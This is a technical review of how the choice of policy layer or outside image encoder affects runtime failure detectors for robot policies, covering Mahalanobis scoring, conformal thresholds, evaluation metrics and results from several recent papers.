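# How the choice of layer and feature extractor affects robot failure detection

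## How a failure detector turns a policy's features into an alarm

A runtime failure detector is software that runs alongside a robot's controller and raises an alarm when the current attempt at a task is likely to fail, so that the robot can stop, back up or hand over to a person. The controller is a learned policy, a neural network that maps camera images, the robot's joint and gripper readings, and sometimes a written instruction to movements. Engineers train most of these policies by imitation, on recordings of people steering a robot through the task. *SAFE* (2025), a paper on failure detection for policies that handle many tasks, puts typical success rates at 80 to 90% on tasks from the training data and 30 to 60% on unfamiliar ones.

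Many failure detectors compare feature vectors from the current attempt with those from successful attempts. A feature vector is a list of numbers that a network computes from an image. The designer can take these vectors from several places in the policy or from a separate image network. Designers often assume that features from deep inside the policy, or from a network trained on the task, track failure more closely, and that features from a generic image network react to scene changes that don't affect the robot.

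### From camera image to action

A robot arm instructed to put a lid on a pot might be controlled by a vision-language-action model (VLA), a policy built on a pretrained vision-language model and then trained to output robot actions. Each camera image first enters a vision encoder, which cuts it into small square patches and outputs one vector, or token, per patch. A 224×224-pixel image cut into 14×14-pixel patches gives 256 tokens. These tokens are the first read-out point, meaning the first place in the network from which a detector could take its features.

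The language-model backbone next takes the image tokens and the tokens for the instruction's words and passes them through a stack of layers, each of which updates tokens with information from other tokens. Every layer's output is a read-out point, so an eighteen-layer backbone has eighteen of them. A fair comparison between layers has to keep the rest of the detector the same.

The last part, the action head, turns the backbone's features into movements, and it differs a good deal between models. OpenVLA and π0-FAST, two of the VLAs in the *SAFE* experiments, have no large separate action network. They generate actions roughly as a language model generates words, as a sequence of discrete tokens, which a fixed procedure converts into movements. For these models, the *SAFE* detector takes its vectors from the final layer, just before the model converts them into output tokens.

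π0 has a separate network for the job, which its developers call the action expert, and it uses flow matching. The action expert starts from random noise and shifts it, over several steps, into a sequence of future movements; at each step it outputs a velocity, meaning the direction and amount by which to shift. *SAFE* reads the vectors just before the last projection into that velocity. There is one such vector for every future action and every flow step, so with fifty actions and ten steps a single decision yields 500 vectors, which the detector must pool into one.

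Because the action expert starts from random noise, two runs on the same image give different features. *VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) deals with this by drawing one noise sample, reusing it for every image, and reading the features at the first flow step, where that sample is a valid input for any image. The paper uses two VLAs that connect backbone and action expert differently. In π0.5 the action expert has access to the backbone's features at every layer, while in X-VLA it gets only the final features of the vision-language encoder. A detail in an early layer of π0.5 can therefore affect the robot's motion even if it is lost by the end of the backbone, whereas in X-VLA it has to survive to the end to have any effect, so the last backbone layer plays a somewhat different role in the two models.

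Many robots run a simpler policy, such as a diffusion policy, which generates actions by removing noise from a random start in many small steps and usually serves one task. In the Stanford dissertation *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, Agia (2026) trained diffusion policies for simulated tasks with a single observation encoder. The encoder turned a point cloud (a set of 3D points from a depth camera) into a feature vector. The policy appended the robot's own position readings, and a second network used the result to remove the noise over 100 steps. Because there is only one encoder, its output is the obvious place to read features.

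The remaining option is to run a general-purpose encoder on the camera image instead of taking features from the policy. Agia tried CLIP, which was trained to match pictures with captions, and a pretrained ResNet, a standard image-recognition network. Neither was trained on the robot's task.

### From features to a failure score

A rollout is one attempt at the task, from start to success or failure. Agia counts a rollout as failed if the robot does not complete the task within the time limit. *SAFE* also gives each rollout a single label, without marking when things went wrong. During a rollout, the policy predicts a chunk of several actions, executes the first few, and predicts again from a new image. Each prediction gives the detector a new set of features, which a scoring rule converts into a single number, the failure score. A higher score means failure is more likely.

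The most common scoring rule in this literature is probably the Mahalanobis distance. Let z be the feature vector at the current timestep, μ the mean of a set of reference vectors, and Σ their covariance matrix, which records how widely the reference vectors spread and which features vary together. Then

d(z) = √[ (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ) ].

The inverse of Σ divides the departure in each direction by the spread of the reference vectors in that direction. Suppose one feature varies among the reference vectors with a standard deviation of 1, and a second, independent feature with a standard deviation of 10. A departure of 5 gives a distance of 5 if it is in the first feature alone, but 0.5 if it is in the second alone.

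Detectors that share this formula can still differ in which reference vectors they use and how they combine the distances. Agia takes the reference vectors from successful rollouts and sums the distances over the rollout, so the score can only rise. Seligmann and colleagues take them from the demonstrations on which they fine-tuned the policy. They compute a separate mean and covariance for each token position, use the largest squared distance across positions, and do not sum over time. They also add a small constant to the diagonal of Σ to keep the inverse numerically stable. The Mahalanobis baseline in *SAFE* is the distance to features from successful rollouts minus the distance to features from failed ones, so it needs examples of failure.

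Four other rules recur. Nearest-neighbour distance measures how far the new vector is from the few reference vectors closest to it. Random network distillation (RND) trains a small network on successful data to reproduce the output of a second network with frozen random weights, and uses the size of its error as the score. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) introduced LogpZO, which trains a flow model to map features of successful data to standard Gaussian noise. LogpZO scores a new vector by the squared length of the noise vector that the model maps it to. A supervised probe is a small classifier, with one or two layers in *SAFE*, trained on features of rollouts that people have labelled as successes or failures.

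In their usual form, all of these except the probe measure unfamiliarity rather than failure. Agia points out that distance scores in general respond to an unusual state without any information on how the policy will behave in it. This is true whether the features come from the policy's own encoder or from CLIP.

### From score to threshold

Scores have no natural scale, so a distance of 40 may be ordinary for one encoder and extreme for another. Designers therefore usually set the alarm threshold with conformal calibration, which does not require knowing the scale in advance and needs only successful rollouts.

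The designer collects n successful runs of the policy under ordinary conditions, none of which were used to fit the scoring rule. For each run, the detector computes the score at every timestep and keeps the maximum. The designer sorts the n maxima from smallest to largest, picks a target false-alarm rate α, and sets the threshold to the value at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, in the sorted list. The detector then raises an alarm whenever the score exceeds the threshold.

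With 19 calibration successes and a target false alarm rate of 10%, the position is 20 × 0.9 = 18, so the threshold is the 18th smallest of the 19 maxima. If a new successful rollout comes about in the same way as those 19, its maximum is equally likely to take any of the 20 ranks when all 20 maxima are sorted from smallest to largest (ties aside). It triggers an alarm only if it ranks 19th or 20th, which has a 2 in 20 chance.

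The false-alarm guarantee covers the whole rollout because the threshold is set using each rollout's maximum score. A threshold that successful scores exceed 10% of the time at any given timestep would stop far more than 10% of successful rollouts, since each rollout has many timesteps at which its score could exceed the threshold.

Statisticians call scores that came about in the same way exchangeable, meaning that shuffling the order of the twenty rollouts would not change the probability of seeing those scores. Independent runs of the same policy under the same conditions meet this requirement, but the policy's training demonstrations do not. When Agia calibrated on those demonstrations to avoid collecting rollouts, the false-alarm rate rose significantly. In the dissertation, Agia attributes this to the policy making larger errors in the states its own actions lead to than in the states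 human demonstrators visited, so its successful rollouts differ from the demonstrations even when nothing in the scene has changed. For a related reason, Agia leaves each calibration rollout's own vectors out of the reference set while scoring it. Otherwise the calibration scores, and therefore the threshold, would be too low.

New tasks can break the condition too. *SAFE* set the threshold using successful rollouts on tasks from the detector's training set, then tested the detector on new tasks. For the probes, the share of successful rollouts without an alarm fell below the guaranteed level on three of five benchmarks.

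Even where the condition holds, the guarantee covers only the average false-alarm rate over possible calibration sets. With 19 successes and a 10% target, an individual detector's false-alarm rate varies around a mean of at most 10%, with a standard deviation of about 6.5 percentage points. Very small sets cannot support strict targets at all. For a task on a real robot, Agia set the threshold at the 95th percentile of only ten successful rollouts, but the rank rule would require the 11th smallest of ten values, which does not exist. The lowest false-alarm rate that ten rollouts can guarantee is one in eleven, or about 9%, with the threshold at the largest of the rollouts' maximum scores.

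A single threshold is also crude in another way. Scores tend to change over the course of a task, for instance when the gripper closes on the lid and covers part of the image, and a threshold loose enough for that moment may be too loose for the rest. Xu and colleagues therefore use a band that varies with time. They split the calibration successes into two groups. From the first they compute the mean score μ_t at each timestep t and a width profile w_t, which is either constant or follows how far the scores in that group strayed from the mean at that moment, with the most extreme rollouts left out. For each rollout in the second group they find the largest amount, in units of w_t, by which its score rises above μ_t at any time. (The formula in their appendix has the subtraction the other way round, which would pick out unusually low scores; an upper band needs it as described here.) A high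 quantile of those amounts, multiplied by w_t, gives the margin h_t. For a new success from the same conditions, the inequality

s_t < μ_t + h_t

holds at every timestep t of the rollout with probability of at least 1 − α, where s_t is the failure score. Xu and colleagues set α to 5%.

The band assumes that timestep 80 falls at roughly the same stage of the task in every rollout. Seligmann and colleagues went back to a constant threshold because their episodes varied too much in length, especially on a task with a drawer.

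### What the choice of features can and cannot change

Calibration uses only the ranks of scores from successful rollouts, so it keeps the false-alarm rate near its target whatever features the detector uses, as long as new successes resemble the calibration ones. Even a calibrated detector that ignored the robot and drew its scores at random would raise an alarm in about 10% of successes, as intended. But it would also catch only about 10% of failures, so it would be worthless. Better features can therefore improve only the detection rate, the share of failed rollouts that trigger an alarm.

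Agia's experiments compared three feature extractors on a simulated task in which two mobile arms close a box. The detector always scored features by Mahalanobis distance and set its threshold at the 95th percentile of 50 successful rollouts. With boxes like those in training, it raised no alarm on 98% of successes when it used the policy's own encoder and 95% when it used CLIP or the ResNet. It detected 25% of failures with the policy's encoder and 100% with either of the others. These detection rates deserve some caution, because the policy succeeded in 91% of those rollouts, leaving few failures to detect, and because the policy's encoder took point clouds while the other two took images.

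Then Agia changed the size and proportions of the box beyond anything in the demonstrations. The policy still closed it in 41% of rollouts, but the detector raised an alarm in every successful rollout with each of the three encoders. These successes were no longer exchangeable with the calibration set, so the guarantee on the false-alarm rate no longer held. For the rollouts that still succeeded, the new box was a benign shift, a change in the scene that does not stop the policy from succeeding. How far such a shift moves the scores depends on what the features respond to, so under a shift the choice of features affects false alarms as well as detections. Here the change was large enough that the choice of encoder made no difference to the false-alarm rate.

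### Measuring a detector

Researchers report detector performance in several ways, and which of two detectors ranks higher can depend on the measure. The table shows ten invented rollouts of the lid task, scored with features from two sources, A and B. Each entry is the rollout's maximum score divided by that source's calibrated threshold, so a value above 1 means an alarm. The number in brackets is when the first alarm occurred, as a fraction of the rollout's length.

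| Rollout | Scene | Outcome | Source A | Source B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | usual | success | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 2 | usual | success | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| 3 | usual | success | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| 4 | usual | success | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| 5 | usual | failure | 1.6 (0.3) | 0.8 |
| 6 | usual | failure | 1.4 (0.5) | 1.3 (0.2) |
| 7 | usual | failure | 1.2 (0.6) | 0.5 |
| 8 | usual | failure | 0.85 | 1.1 (0.4) |
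| 9 | new tablecloth | success | 1.3 (0.1) | 0.75 |
| 10 | new tablecloth | success | 1.1 (0.2) | 0.65 |

In the first eight rollouts neither source causes a false alarm. Source A catches three of the four failures and source B two. Balanced accuracy, the average of the detection rate and the share of successes left without an alarm, is 87.5% for A and 75% for B. (Xu and colleagues also report a weighted accuracy, in which the detection rate counts in proportion to the share of successful rollouts and the unalarmed successes in proportion to the share of failed ones.)

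ROC-AUC doesn't require choosing a threshold. It is the area under the curve of detection rate against false-alarm rate across all thresholds, and it equals the probability that a random failed rollout scores higher than a random successful one, so 50% is chance. Four failures and four successes make sixteen failure-success pairs. The failure scores higher in fifteen of them with source A (94%) and in twelve with source B (75%).

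With the tablecloth rollouts included, A raises an alarm in two of six successes, and its balanced accuracy drops to 71%, below B's unchanged 75%. A still has the higher ROC-AUC, at 83% against 75%. The two measures rank the detectors differently because ROC-AUC measures how well a detector can separate the ten rollouts when the threshold is free to vary, while balanced accuracy here depends on the threshold that the designer fixed before anyone changed the tablecloth. A robot in use has to rely on a threshold fixed in advance.

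*SAFE* computes ROC-AUC from the maximum score in each rollout, as in the table, and describes how differences in rollout length can distort the result. LIBERO, a widely used simulation benchmark, ends a rollout as soon as the robot succeeds but lets failures run to the time limit. A score that only counted elapsed time would therefore separate successes from failures perfectly. To prevent this, *SAFE* cuts all rollouts of a task to the length of the shortest one. Scores that accumulate over time, such as Agia's, are especially prone to this problem.

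Seligmann and colleagues report the area under the precision-recall curve, which also covers all thresholds. Recall is the detection rate, and precision is the share of alarms that are real failures. Chance level for this area is the share of failures among the test rollouts, which is 50% for the first eight rows of the table and 40% for all ten. A value of 0.6 is therefore good on a task where the policy rarely fails but poor on one where it usually fails, so averages across tasks with different failure rates are hard to interpret.

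Detection time is the moment of the first alarm, but papers measure it differently. *SAFE* averages it over failed rollouts as a fraction of rollout length, counting a missed failure as 1. By this measure, source A in the table scores 0.6 and source B 0.65. Without the misses, the order reverses, with A at 0.47 and B at 0.3, because B is quick on the two failures it catches. Xu and colleagues average the first threshold crossing over test rollouts and give no value when no rollout triggers an alarm. Seligmann and colleagues combine detection time with precision and recall, which avoids rewarding a detector for speed alone. Speed alone can mislead, as in Agia's test with the resized box, where the policy's own encoder gave the fastest alarms of any method on failed rollouts, after 1.6 seconds on average, but the detector also stopped every rollout that would have succeeded.

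## General-purpose image encoders compared with the policy's own encoder

The box-closing experiment in Agia's dissertation, which directly compares the policy's own encoder with two generic ones, CLIP and ResNet18, comes from *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2024). The experiment evaluated Sentinel, a detector that compares the policy's successive action predictions and also uses a vision-language model to judge from video whether the robot is making progress. The three encoders served only as baselines, so Agia and colleagues say little about how they differ from one another. The policies were single-task diffusion policies, and CLIP and ResNet18 were already several years old, so the results don't cover VLAs or newer image encoders.

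### The box-closing test

The two simulated arms have 24 seconds to fold the box's three lids. The policy learned the task from 50 scripted demonstrations, and its encoder is a small PointNet++, a network that processes point clouds. Agia and colleagues also ran CLIP ViT-B/32 (the version that cuts an image into 32×32-pixel patches) and ResNet18 on the camera image without further training. They computed the same summed Mahalanobis score from each of the three encoders and calibrated it on 50 successful rollouts. They removed by hand any of those rollouts with unacceptable behaviour, such as jittery motion, because a detector that treats jitter as normal won't raise an alarm for it.

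In tests, scoring by the Mahalanobis distance was more stable than scoring by the distance to the one, five or ten nearest reference vectors. Adding the positions of the two grippers to the point-cloud features made no difference.

The table gives detection rate, false-alarm rate and mean time to the first alarm in failed rollouts. The last row is for the part of Sentinel that uses no image features. It measures how much the policy's action predictions disagree with those it made a moment earlier for the same period.

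| Score computed from | Usual boxes: detection / false alarms / time | Resized boxes: detection / false alarms / time | Both together: detection / false alarms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Policy's encoder | 25% / 2% / 16.3 s | 100% / 100% / 1.6 s | 94% / 30% |
| CLIP | 100% / 5% / 15.7 s | 100% / 100% / 8.2 s | 100% / 32% |
| ResNet18 | 100% / 5% / 17.9 s | 100% / 100% / 15.5 s | 100% / 32% |
| Action consistency | 100% / 6% / 7.2 s | 99% / 7% / 14.7 s | 99% / 6% |

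The false-alarm rate of about 30% in the last column averages 2 to 5% on usual boxes and 100% on resized ones, so it would change with the proportion of resized boxes in the test. This average misleadingly makes the three encoders look mediocre but usable, when on resized boxes all three detectors did the same as one that always raises an alarm.

On usual boxes, the policy's encoder looks much worse than the others, but the comparison is based on few failures. At a success rate of 91%, 100 test rollouts would contain about nine failures, and 50 would contain four or five. With nine failures, it would be unlikely for one encoder to catch two and another to catch all nine by chance. With four, a gap as wide as one against four would occur by chance about one time in seven.

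Summing the distances probably helped the generic encoders too. A Mahalanobis distance is never negative, and with many features even an ordinary vector lies some way from the mean. If the d features are independent and normally distributed, the distance is close to √d and varies by only about 0.7 either way. ResNet18 outputs 512 features, so in this idealised case every ordinary timestep adds about 23 to the sum, give or take 3%, and the sum grows almost in proportion to elapsed time. A successful rollout stops once the robot has closed the box, while a failed one runs to the 24-second limit. The failed one will therefore tend to cross a threshold set on successes even if nothing in its images looks odd.

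The alarm times fit this explanation. Alarms came after 16 seconds on average with CLIP and 18 with ResNet18, but after only 7 with the action-consistency score, which was summed and calibrated in the same way. The explanation leaves open why the policy's encoder, with the same summing, missed three quarters of the failures. Its features may have varied more among the successful rollouts, which would have raised the threshold, or its features for failed rollouts may have resembled those for successful ones.

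The results on resized boxes don't fit well with the idea that generic features are the ones that overreact. If an encoder's features barely responded to box size, the detector should have taken about as long to raise an alarm on resized boxes as on usual ones. With ResNet18 the times were roughly similar, at 15.5 seconds on resized boxes and 17.9 on usual ones. With the policy's encoder, the time fell from 16.3 seconds on usual boxes to 1.6 on resized ones, so the task-trained encoder seems to have reacted most strongly to a change that the policy could often handle.

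However, the policy's encoder received point clouds, while the other two received camera images. Agia and colleagues chose point clouds for the policy because they make changes in an object's size and position more salient. They note that a 5% increase in an object's size may hardly show in an image. The encoders therefore differ in both training and input, and the difference in input alone could explain the order of the alarm times. A controlled test would need a policy that works from camera images and would give every encoder the same images.

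### A second task, and the effect of rollout length

Agia and colleagues also report an embedding detector, which scores an encoder's features by distance, on PushT. In this simulated task, the robot pushes a T-shaped block onto a matching outline. They plot only the best detector of each family, so the plot does not show how the three encoders compare. The best embedding detector did well, but only action consistency exceeded 90% balanced accuracy. They comment that unfamiliar states happen to go together with failure on this task. They list no embedding detectors for their other two tasks, covering an object with a cloth in simulation and pushing a real chair under a table.

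Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, later used the same PushT rollouts and got very different results. Three detectors that use the policy's own features reached balanced accuracies of only 55 to 58%, barely above chance. The action-consistency score, which had passed 90% in the earlier paper, fell to 71%. Römer and colleagues summed scores over a window of recent timesteps (15 for action consistency) instead of the whole rollout, and they averaged results over ten thresholds, from the 90th to the 99th percentile, instead of using only the 95th.

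They conclude from a separate comparison that scores summed over the whole rollout detect failures mainly because failed rollouts are longer. If that is right, the good result for embeddings on PushT in 2024 is also partly due to the clock effect, and it is weak evidence for any encoder. However, the two papers scored the embeddings by different rules, which could also explain the difference in their results.

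### Detectors built on the policy's encoder

FIPER, the detector by Römer and colleagues, raises an alarm only when its scores for unfamiliar observations and for uncertainty in the policy's actions are both high. The observation score uses random network distillation, in which one network learns to imitate a frozen random network. Both networks take the output of the policy's observation encoder, which also stays frozen. Römer and colleagues trained the imitating network on 50 successful rollouts per simulated task and ten per real task.

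They give two reasons for working in the policy's feature space instead of on raw images. First, the encoder learned its features together with the rest of the policy, so it should already have dropped details that don't matter for the actions. A detector on raw images cannot distinguish visual noise from the things that lead to failure, so it may raise many false alarms on real robots. Second, because the feature extractor is already trained, a few dozen rollouts are enough to train the rest of the detector.

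Römer and colleagues tried random network distillation on raw images and report that the policy's features "performed significantly better", but they give no numbers. Even if that result holds, it does not show that the policy's features are better than those of CLIP or ResNet18. A pretrained image encoder also discards most pixel noise and leaves only a small network to train, so the argument about data applies to it equally. The remaining claim is that training on the task removes the right details, and a comparison with raw images cannot test that. Römer and colleagues could have tested it by comparing the policy's image encoder, which is itself a ResNet-18, with a second copy that had ordinary pretrained weights, because the two would have differed only in their training.

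Their table gives detection and false-alarm rates across five tasks for detectors that use the policy's features. The three scoring rules are random network distillation, LogpZO, and the distance to the nearest cluster centre of the reference vectors.

| Task (test rollouts) | Random network distillation | LogpZO | Distance to cluster centre |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sorting blocks (400) | 92% / 74% | 57% / 23% | 93% / 80% |
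| Stacking blocks (800) | 98% / 58% | 48% / 10% | 100% / 49% |
| PushT (300) | 80% / 69% | 17% / 7% | 100% / 83% |
| Folding a rope, real robot (20) | 77% / 33% | 54% / 24% | 100% / 70% |
| Pushing a chair, real robot (20) | 98% / 39% | 100% / 17% | 100% / 100% |
| Average | 89% / 55% | 55% / 16% | 99% / 76% |

The thresholds were set for false-alarm rates between 1 and 10%, but most of the detectors far exceeded those rates, so using the policy's own encoder was not enough to keep false alarms down. Most of the test rollouts had altered scenes, such as blocks of a new size or a chair in a new position, which breaks the condition for the conformal guarantee. The clustering rule also used a separate threshold at each timestep, which gives no guarantee for a whole rollout. Römer and colleagues calibrated on the same rollouts they used to train the detectors, which tends to make the calibration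 scores too low, and they suggest that separating the two sets might help. Even so, the figures are somewhat flattering, because the researchers chose each rule's window length and type of threshold by its performance on these same five tasks.

Another analysis is more favorable to the policy's features. It compares successful and failed rollouts under usual and altered conditions. A useful score should be lower for successes in altered scenes than for failures in usual ones, even though the altered scenes are less familiar. Random network distillation showed this gap clearly on average, and the gap was wider than with the other two rules. But an average gap does not guarantee a usable detector, because the robot stops if the score crosses the threshold even once. More than half of the successful rollouts still set off an alarm.

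The full FIPER detector cuts the average false-alarm rate to 35% while catching 92% of failures. It raises an alarm only when the policy's actions also look uncertain, so the improvement comes from this second score, not from better image features.

### What the detectors of Xu and colleagues take as input

Xu and colleagues, who introduced LogpZO, compared nine scoring rules in their 2025 paper. Their "observation" combines features extracted from the camera images with the robot's own state, both from the last two timesteps. Five of the rules, including LogpZO, use only the observation. Two use only the predicted actions, and two, including random network distillation, use both.

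Where a rule could accept more than one kind of input, the paper uses the one that worked best. Its overview lists the chosen input for each rule but not the scores of the rejected ones. Because the input changes along with the rule, a ranking of the nine rules does not show which input is best. For example, LogpZO may do well because of its flow model or because it leaves out the actions.

Xu and colleagues gave random network distillation both observations and actions, while Römer and colleagues gave it observations alone. The FIPER paper comes closest to testing the choice of input directly, because it also includes a version of the method that scores the policy's actions. Averaged over the five tasks, this version caught 43% of failures with 20% false alarms, while the version that uses the policy's features caught 89% with 55% false alarms. Their balanced accuracies were 62% and 67%.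 The choice of input therefore affected how readily the detector raised alarms far more than how well it separated failures from successes.

### World-model features as an outside encoder

A world model is a network that predicts how a scene will develop, and some take the robot's planned actions into account. In *Foresight*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) built a failure detector on one of these, V-JEPA 2-AC, whose visual encoder learned general features from internet video.

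The detector takes eight camera frames and the policy's next chunk of actions, and doesn't need the policy's internal features. The frozen visual encoder turns the frames into features, and a second network predicts the features that should follow if the robot carries out the actions. The detector averages the prediction over the image into a vector of 1,408 numbers. A small classifier, trained on rollouts labelled only as successes or failures, turns the sequence of vectors into failure scores.

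This detector uses a general-purpose visual encoder, but Zhang and colleagues trained its predicting network from scratch on robot rollouts from each benchmark. It also receives actions, which carry information about what the policy is about to do and which CLIP never receives. If this detector won, it would show that an outside model can match the policy's own features, but not that an off-the-shelf image encoder can.

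The main baseline is the *SAFE* detector, which reads features from inside the policy and learns from the same kind of labels. Both detectors have an MLP version, which classifies each timestep separately, and an LSTM version, which carries a memory from one timestep to the next. Their features can therefore be compared fairly closely. The table shows ROC-AUC for each detector with each classifier. The first three rows are simulated benchmarks, in which successful rollouts last about 250, 1,500 and 8,600 steps on average. The other four rows are from real robots.

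| Setting and policy | LSTM, policy features | LSTM, world-model features | MLP, policy features | MLP, world-model features |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LIBERO-Long, π0-FAST | 91% | 86% | 52% | 88% |
| ManiSkill-Long, π0-FAST | 82% | 76% | 61% | 70% |
| BEHAVIOR-1K, modified π0.5 | 72% | 75% | 50% | 73% |
| ReactorX arm, ACT | 70% | 85% | 89% | 50% |
| ReactorX arm, π0.5 | 75% | 85% | 66% | 55% |
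| ReactorX arm, SmolVLA | 43% | 64% | 64% | 53% |
| Franka arm, GR00T N1.5 | 79% | 66% | 50% | 59% |

In six of the seven settings, whether the world model's features or the policy's do better depends on whether the classifier is an LSTM or an MLP. The world model's features do better with both classifiers only on BEHAVIOR-1K, where their lead with the LSTM is three points. Some of the results near 50% seem more likely to reflect a classifier that failed to learn than poor features, since the policy features that give 52% with the MLP on LIBERO-Long give 91% with the LSTM. The real-robot results are also noisy. For π0.5 on the ReactorX arm, the MLP on policy features has a standard deviation of 36 points across three splits of the data.

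Zhang and colleagues recommend a third classifier, a Transformer. Using world-model features, it beat an LSTM using policy features in every setting except LIBERO-Long, but the study did not test a Transformer on policy features. Replacing the LSTM with the Transformer on world-model features raised ROC-AUC from 64% to 79% for SmolVLA and from 66% to 89% on the Franka arm, and a detector using policy features might have improved as much.

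### Access to the policy, and objects it ignores

An outside encoder is easier to justify on practical grounds than on accuracy. A detector built on CLIP needs only the camera image, so it works with a policy whose internals the operator cannot read. Using the policy's own features takes almost no extra computation, because the policy computes them anyway. A small image network adds only a modest amount, but Zhang and colleagues name computation and delay as a key limitation of their much larger world model, especially on tasks that need fast reactions.

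A detector that uses an outside encoder can also be moved from one policy to another, because the encoder's vectors have the same size and meaning whichever policy controls the robot. Zhang and colleagues tested this on real robots. A detector trained on π0.5 rollouts reached a ROC-AUC of 94% on rollouts of ACT, a policy that is not a VLA. A detector trained on ACT reached 56% on π0.5, close to chance. They suggest this is because π0.5 sometimes recovers from mistakes. If it is told to pick up a toy lion and then a banana, it may miss the lion, take the banana and go back for the lion, whereas ACT tends to fail after the first miss. A detector trained only on ACT may classify this recovery as a failure. Shared features therefore do not remove the need for new data, and the threshold needs recalibrating anyway, since a new policy's successful rollouts won't resemble the old ones.

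Generic encoders may also respond to objects that the policy ignores. On the real chair-pushing robot of Agia and colleagues, a segmentation model uses a text description to pick out the objects relevant to the task, and the policy receives only the points on those objects. A detector that reads the policy's encoder can therefore react to a bag on the floor only through its effects once the chair hits it. A detector running CLIP on the whole camera image could respond to the bag beforehand. However, it could equally respond to a bag against the far wall that the chair will never touch, and the distance from the reference vectors does not distinguish the two cases.

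## Why irrelevant scene changes raise false alarms

The expectation that general-purpose encoders react more than task-trained ones to irrelevant changes, such as a bag against the far wall, rests on an argument with three premises and a conclusion:

1. A distance score rises whenever the features move away from the reference vectors, whatever moved them.
2. A general-purpose encoder keeps information about lighting, background and clutter, so its features move when these change.
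3. Training a network to predict actions makes it discard whatever does not affect the actions.
4. A detector that reads task-trained features will therefore raise fewer false alarms when something irrelevant changes.

The formulas imply that distance scores rise with any movement. The claims about what each kind of encoder keeps are empirical, and they have less evidence than their popularity suggests. In Agia's resized-box test, the task-trained encoder gave the fastest alarms, which goes against the conclusion, although that encoder also received a different kind of input.

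### Which changes are irrelevant

Only the outcome of a rollout can show whether a shift was benign. *EqC* (2026), a paper on robots that keep learning after deployment, labels rollouts by outcome. It labels successes as needing no alarm, however strange the scene looked, and failures as needing one even in a familiar scene, where the robot may still lose its grip or build up small control errors.

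The same change can be benign for one policy and not for another. Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, measured this by taking the 40 tasks of the LIBERO simulation benchmark and altering one aspect of the scene at a time. They made seven kinds of change:

- Background: new textures for the walls, the table or the floor, with the wall textures drawn from a set of 950.
- Lighting: a different colour, direction or strength of highlights, or no shadows.
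- Layout: extra objects from a pool of 416, or a target object in a new position.
- Camera: a main camera up to twice as far away, moved around the scene, or turned by 2 to 10 degrees.
- Robot: different starting angles for the arm's joints.
- Language: a reworded instruction.
- Noise: blur, fog or distortion in the image.

The table gives the share of successful rollouts for four policies. OpenVLA-OFT is a variant of OpenVLA that outputs continuous actions and also receives images from a camera on the robot's wrist. The third row shows the same model without the wrist camera.

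| Policy | Original | Background | Lighting | Noise | Layout | Language | Camera | Robot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenVLA | 77% | 25% | 4% | 19% | 32% | 27% | 1% | 4% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97% | 92% | 86% | 77% | 77% | 82% | 60% | 37% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, no wrist camera | 95% | 93% | 68% | 51% | 72% | 73% | 17% | 44% |
| π0 | 94% | 79% | 80% | 79% | 70% | 61% | 16% | 7% |

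New background textures lower OpenVLA-OFT's success rate by about five percentage points and OpenVLA's by about fifty. If the same detector raised an alarm on every rollout with a new background, 92% of its alarms would be false for OpenVLA-OFT and 25% for OpenVLA, even in the same scenes.

Fei and colleagues also replaced the main camera's image with a black frame and left the wrist camera on. Three of the policies still succeeded in 43 to 67% of rollouts. A detector that ran an image encoder on the main camera would presumably raise a false alarm in every one of these successful rollouts.

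The final benchmark contains the 10,030 tasks that remained from an initial 14,000 altered tasks after removing those that all or most of the tested policies solved. These tasks are graded from level 1, which all four reference policies solved, to level 5, which none did. Removing the easy tasks makes sense for comparing policies, but those tasks contained the shifts that were harmless to nearly every policy, which are the most useful for measuring false alarms. The loss may be small, because the published success rates hardly changed after the cut.

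Newer policies succeed in many more of these scenes. The policy in *ΔWAM* (2026) has a success rate of 87.8% across all seven kinds of change, compared with 15.6% for OpenVLA. A detector that raised an alarm at every shift would be right in 84% of cases with OpenVLA and 12% with the newer policy. A detector that responds to unfamiliarity therefore becomes less useful as policies improve, even if its features stay the same.

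### A worked example

Suppose a detector uses two features. The task feature measures something like the gripper's position relative to a lid, and its standard deviation across successful rollouts is 1. The lighting feature measures the brightness of the room. Its standard deviation is only 0.1, because the operators recorded all the successful rollouts under the same lamps. If the features are independent and both have a mean of zero, the squared Mahalanobis distance is

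d² = (task feature / 1)² + (lighting feature / 0.1)².

With normally distributed features, 95% of ordinary timesteps have a squared distance below 5.99, so this is the threshold.

Suppose someone opens a blind and the lighting feature moves by 0.5. The score is (0.5 / 0.1)² = 25, and the detector raises an alarm even though the policy would have succeeded. In another rollout, the gripper misses the lid and the task feature moves by 3. The score is 9, and the detector correctly raises an alarm. No threshold can catch the missed lid without also flagging the lighting change, because the lighting change has the higher score.

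The 5.99 threshold keeps false alarms at 5% for a single timestep. Keeping them at 5% over 50 independent timesteps would require a threshold of about 13.8. With that threshold, the detector would raise a false alarm for the blind and no alarm for the missed lid.

The lighting change scores highly because lighting hardly varied in the reference data, not because the change was large. *Accurate and fast anomaly detection in industrial processes and IoT environments* (2024) also describes how the distance rises most steeply in the directions where normal data vary least. This can be useful in a factory, where a change in a normally constant reading may reveal a fault. In robotics, the directions with the least variation may just reflect how uniform the laboratory was.

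The designer could also collect successful rollouts with the blind open. If these make up half of the reference set, the mean of the lighting feature moves to halfway between the two lighting conditions, and its standard deviation rises to about 0.27. Either condition then adds only about 0.9 to the score, and the failure still stands out. If the designer uses the new rollouts only to set the threshold, the threshold rises above 25 and the detector misses the failure.

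### Whether training on actions removes the lighting

One argument for task-trained features is that training on actions weakens the lighting feature. If training shrinks this feature 100-fold, opening the blind moves it by only 0.005, but its standard deviation also shrinks, from 0.1 to 0.001. The shift is still 5 standard deviations, so the score is still 25.

This holds for every invertible linear change to the features. If a layer multiplies the features by an invertible matrix A, their mean becomes Aμ and their covariance AΣAᵀ, so

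(Az − Aμ)ᵀ (AΣAᵀ)⁻¹ (Az − Aμ) = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ).

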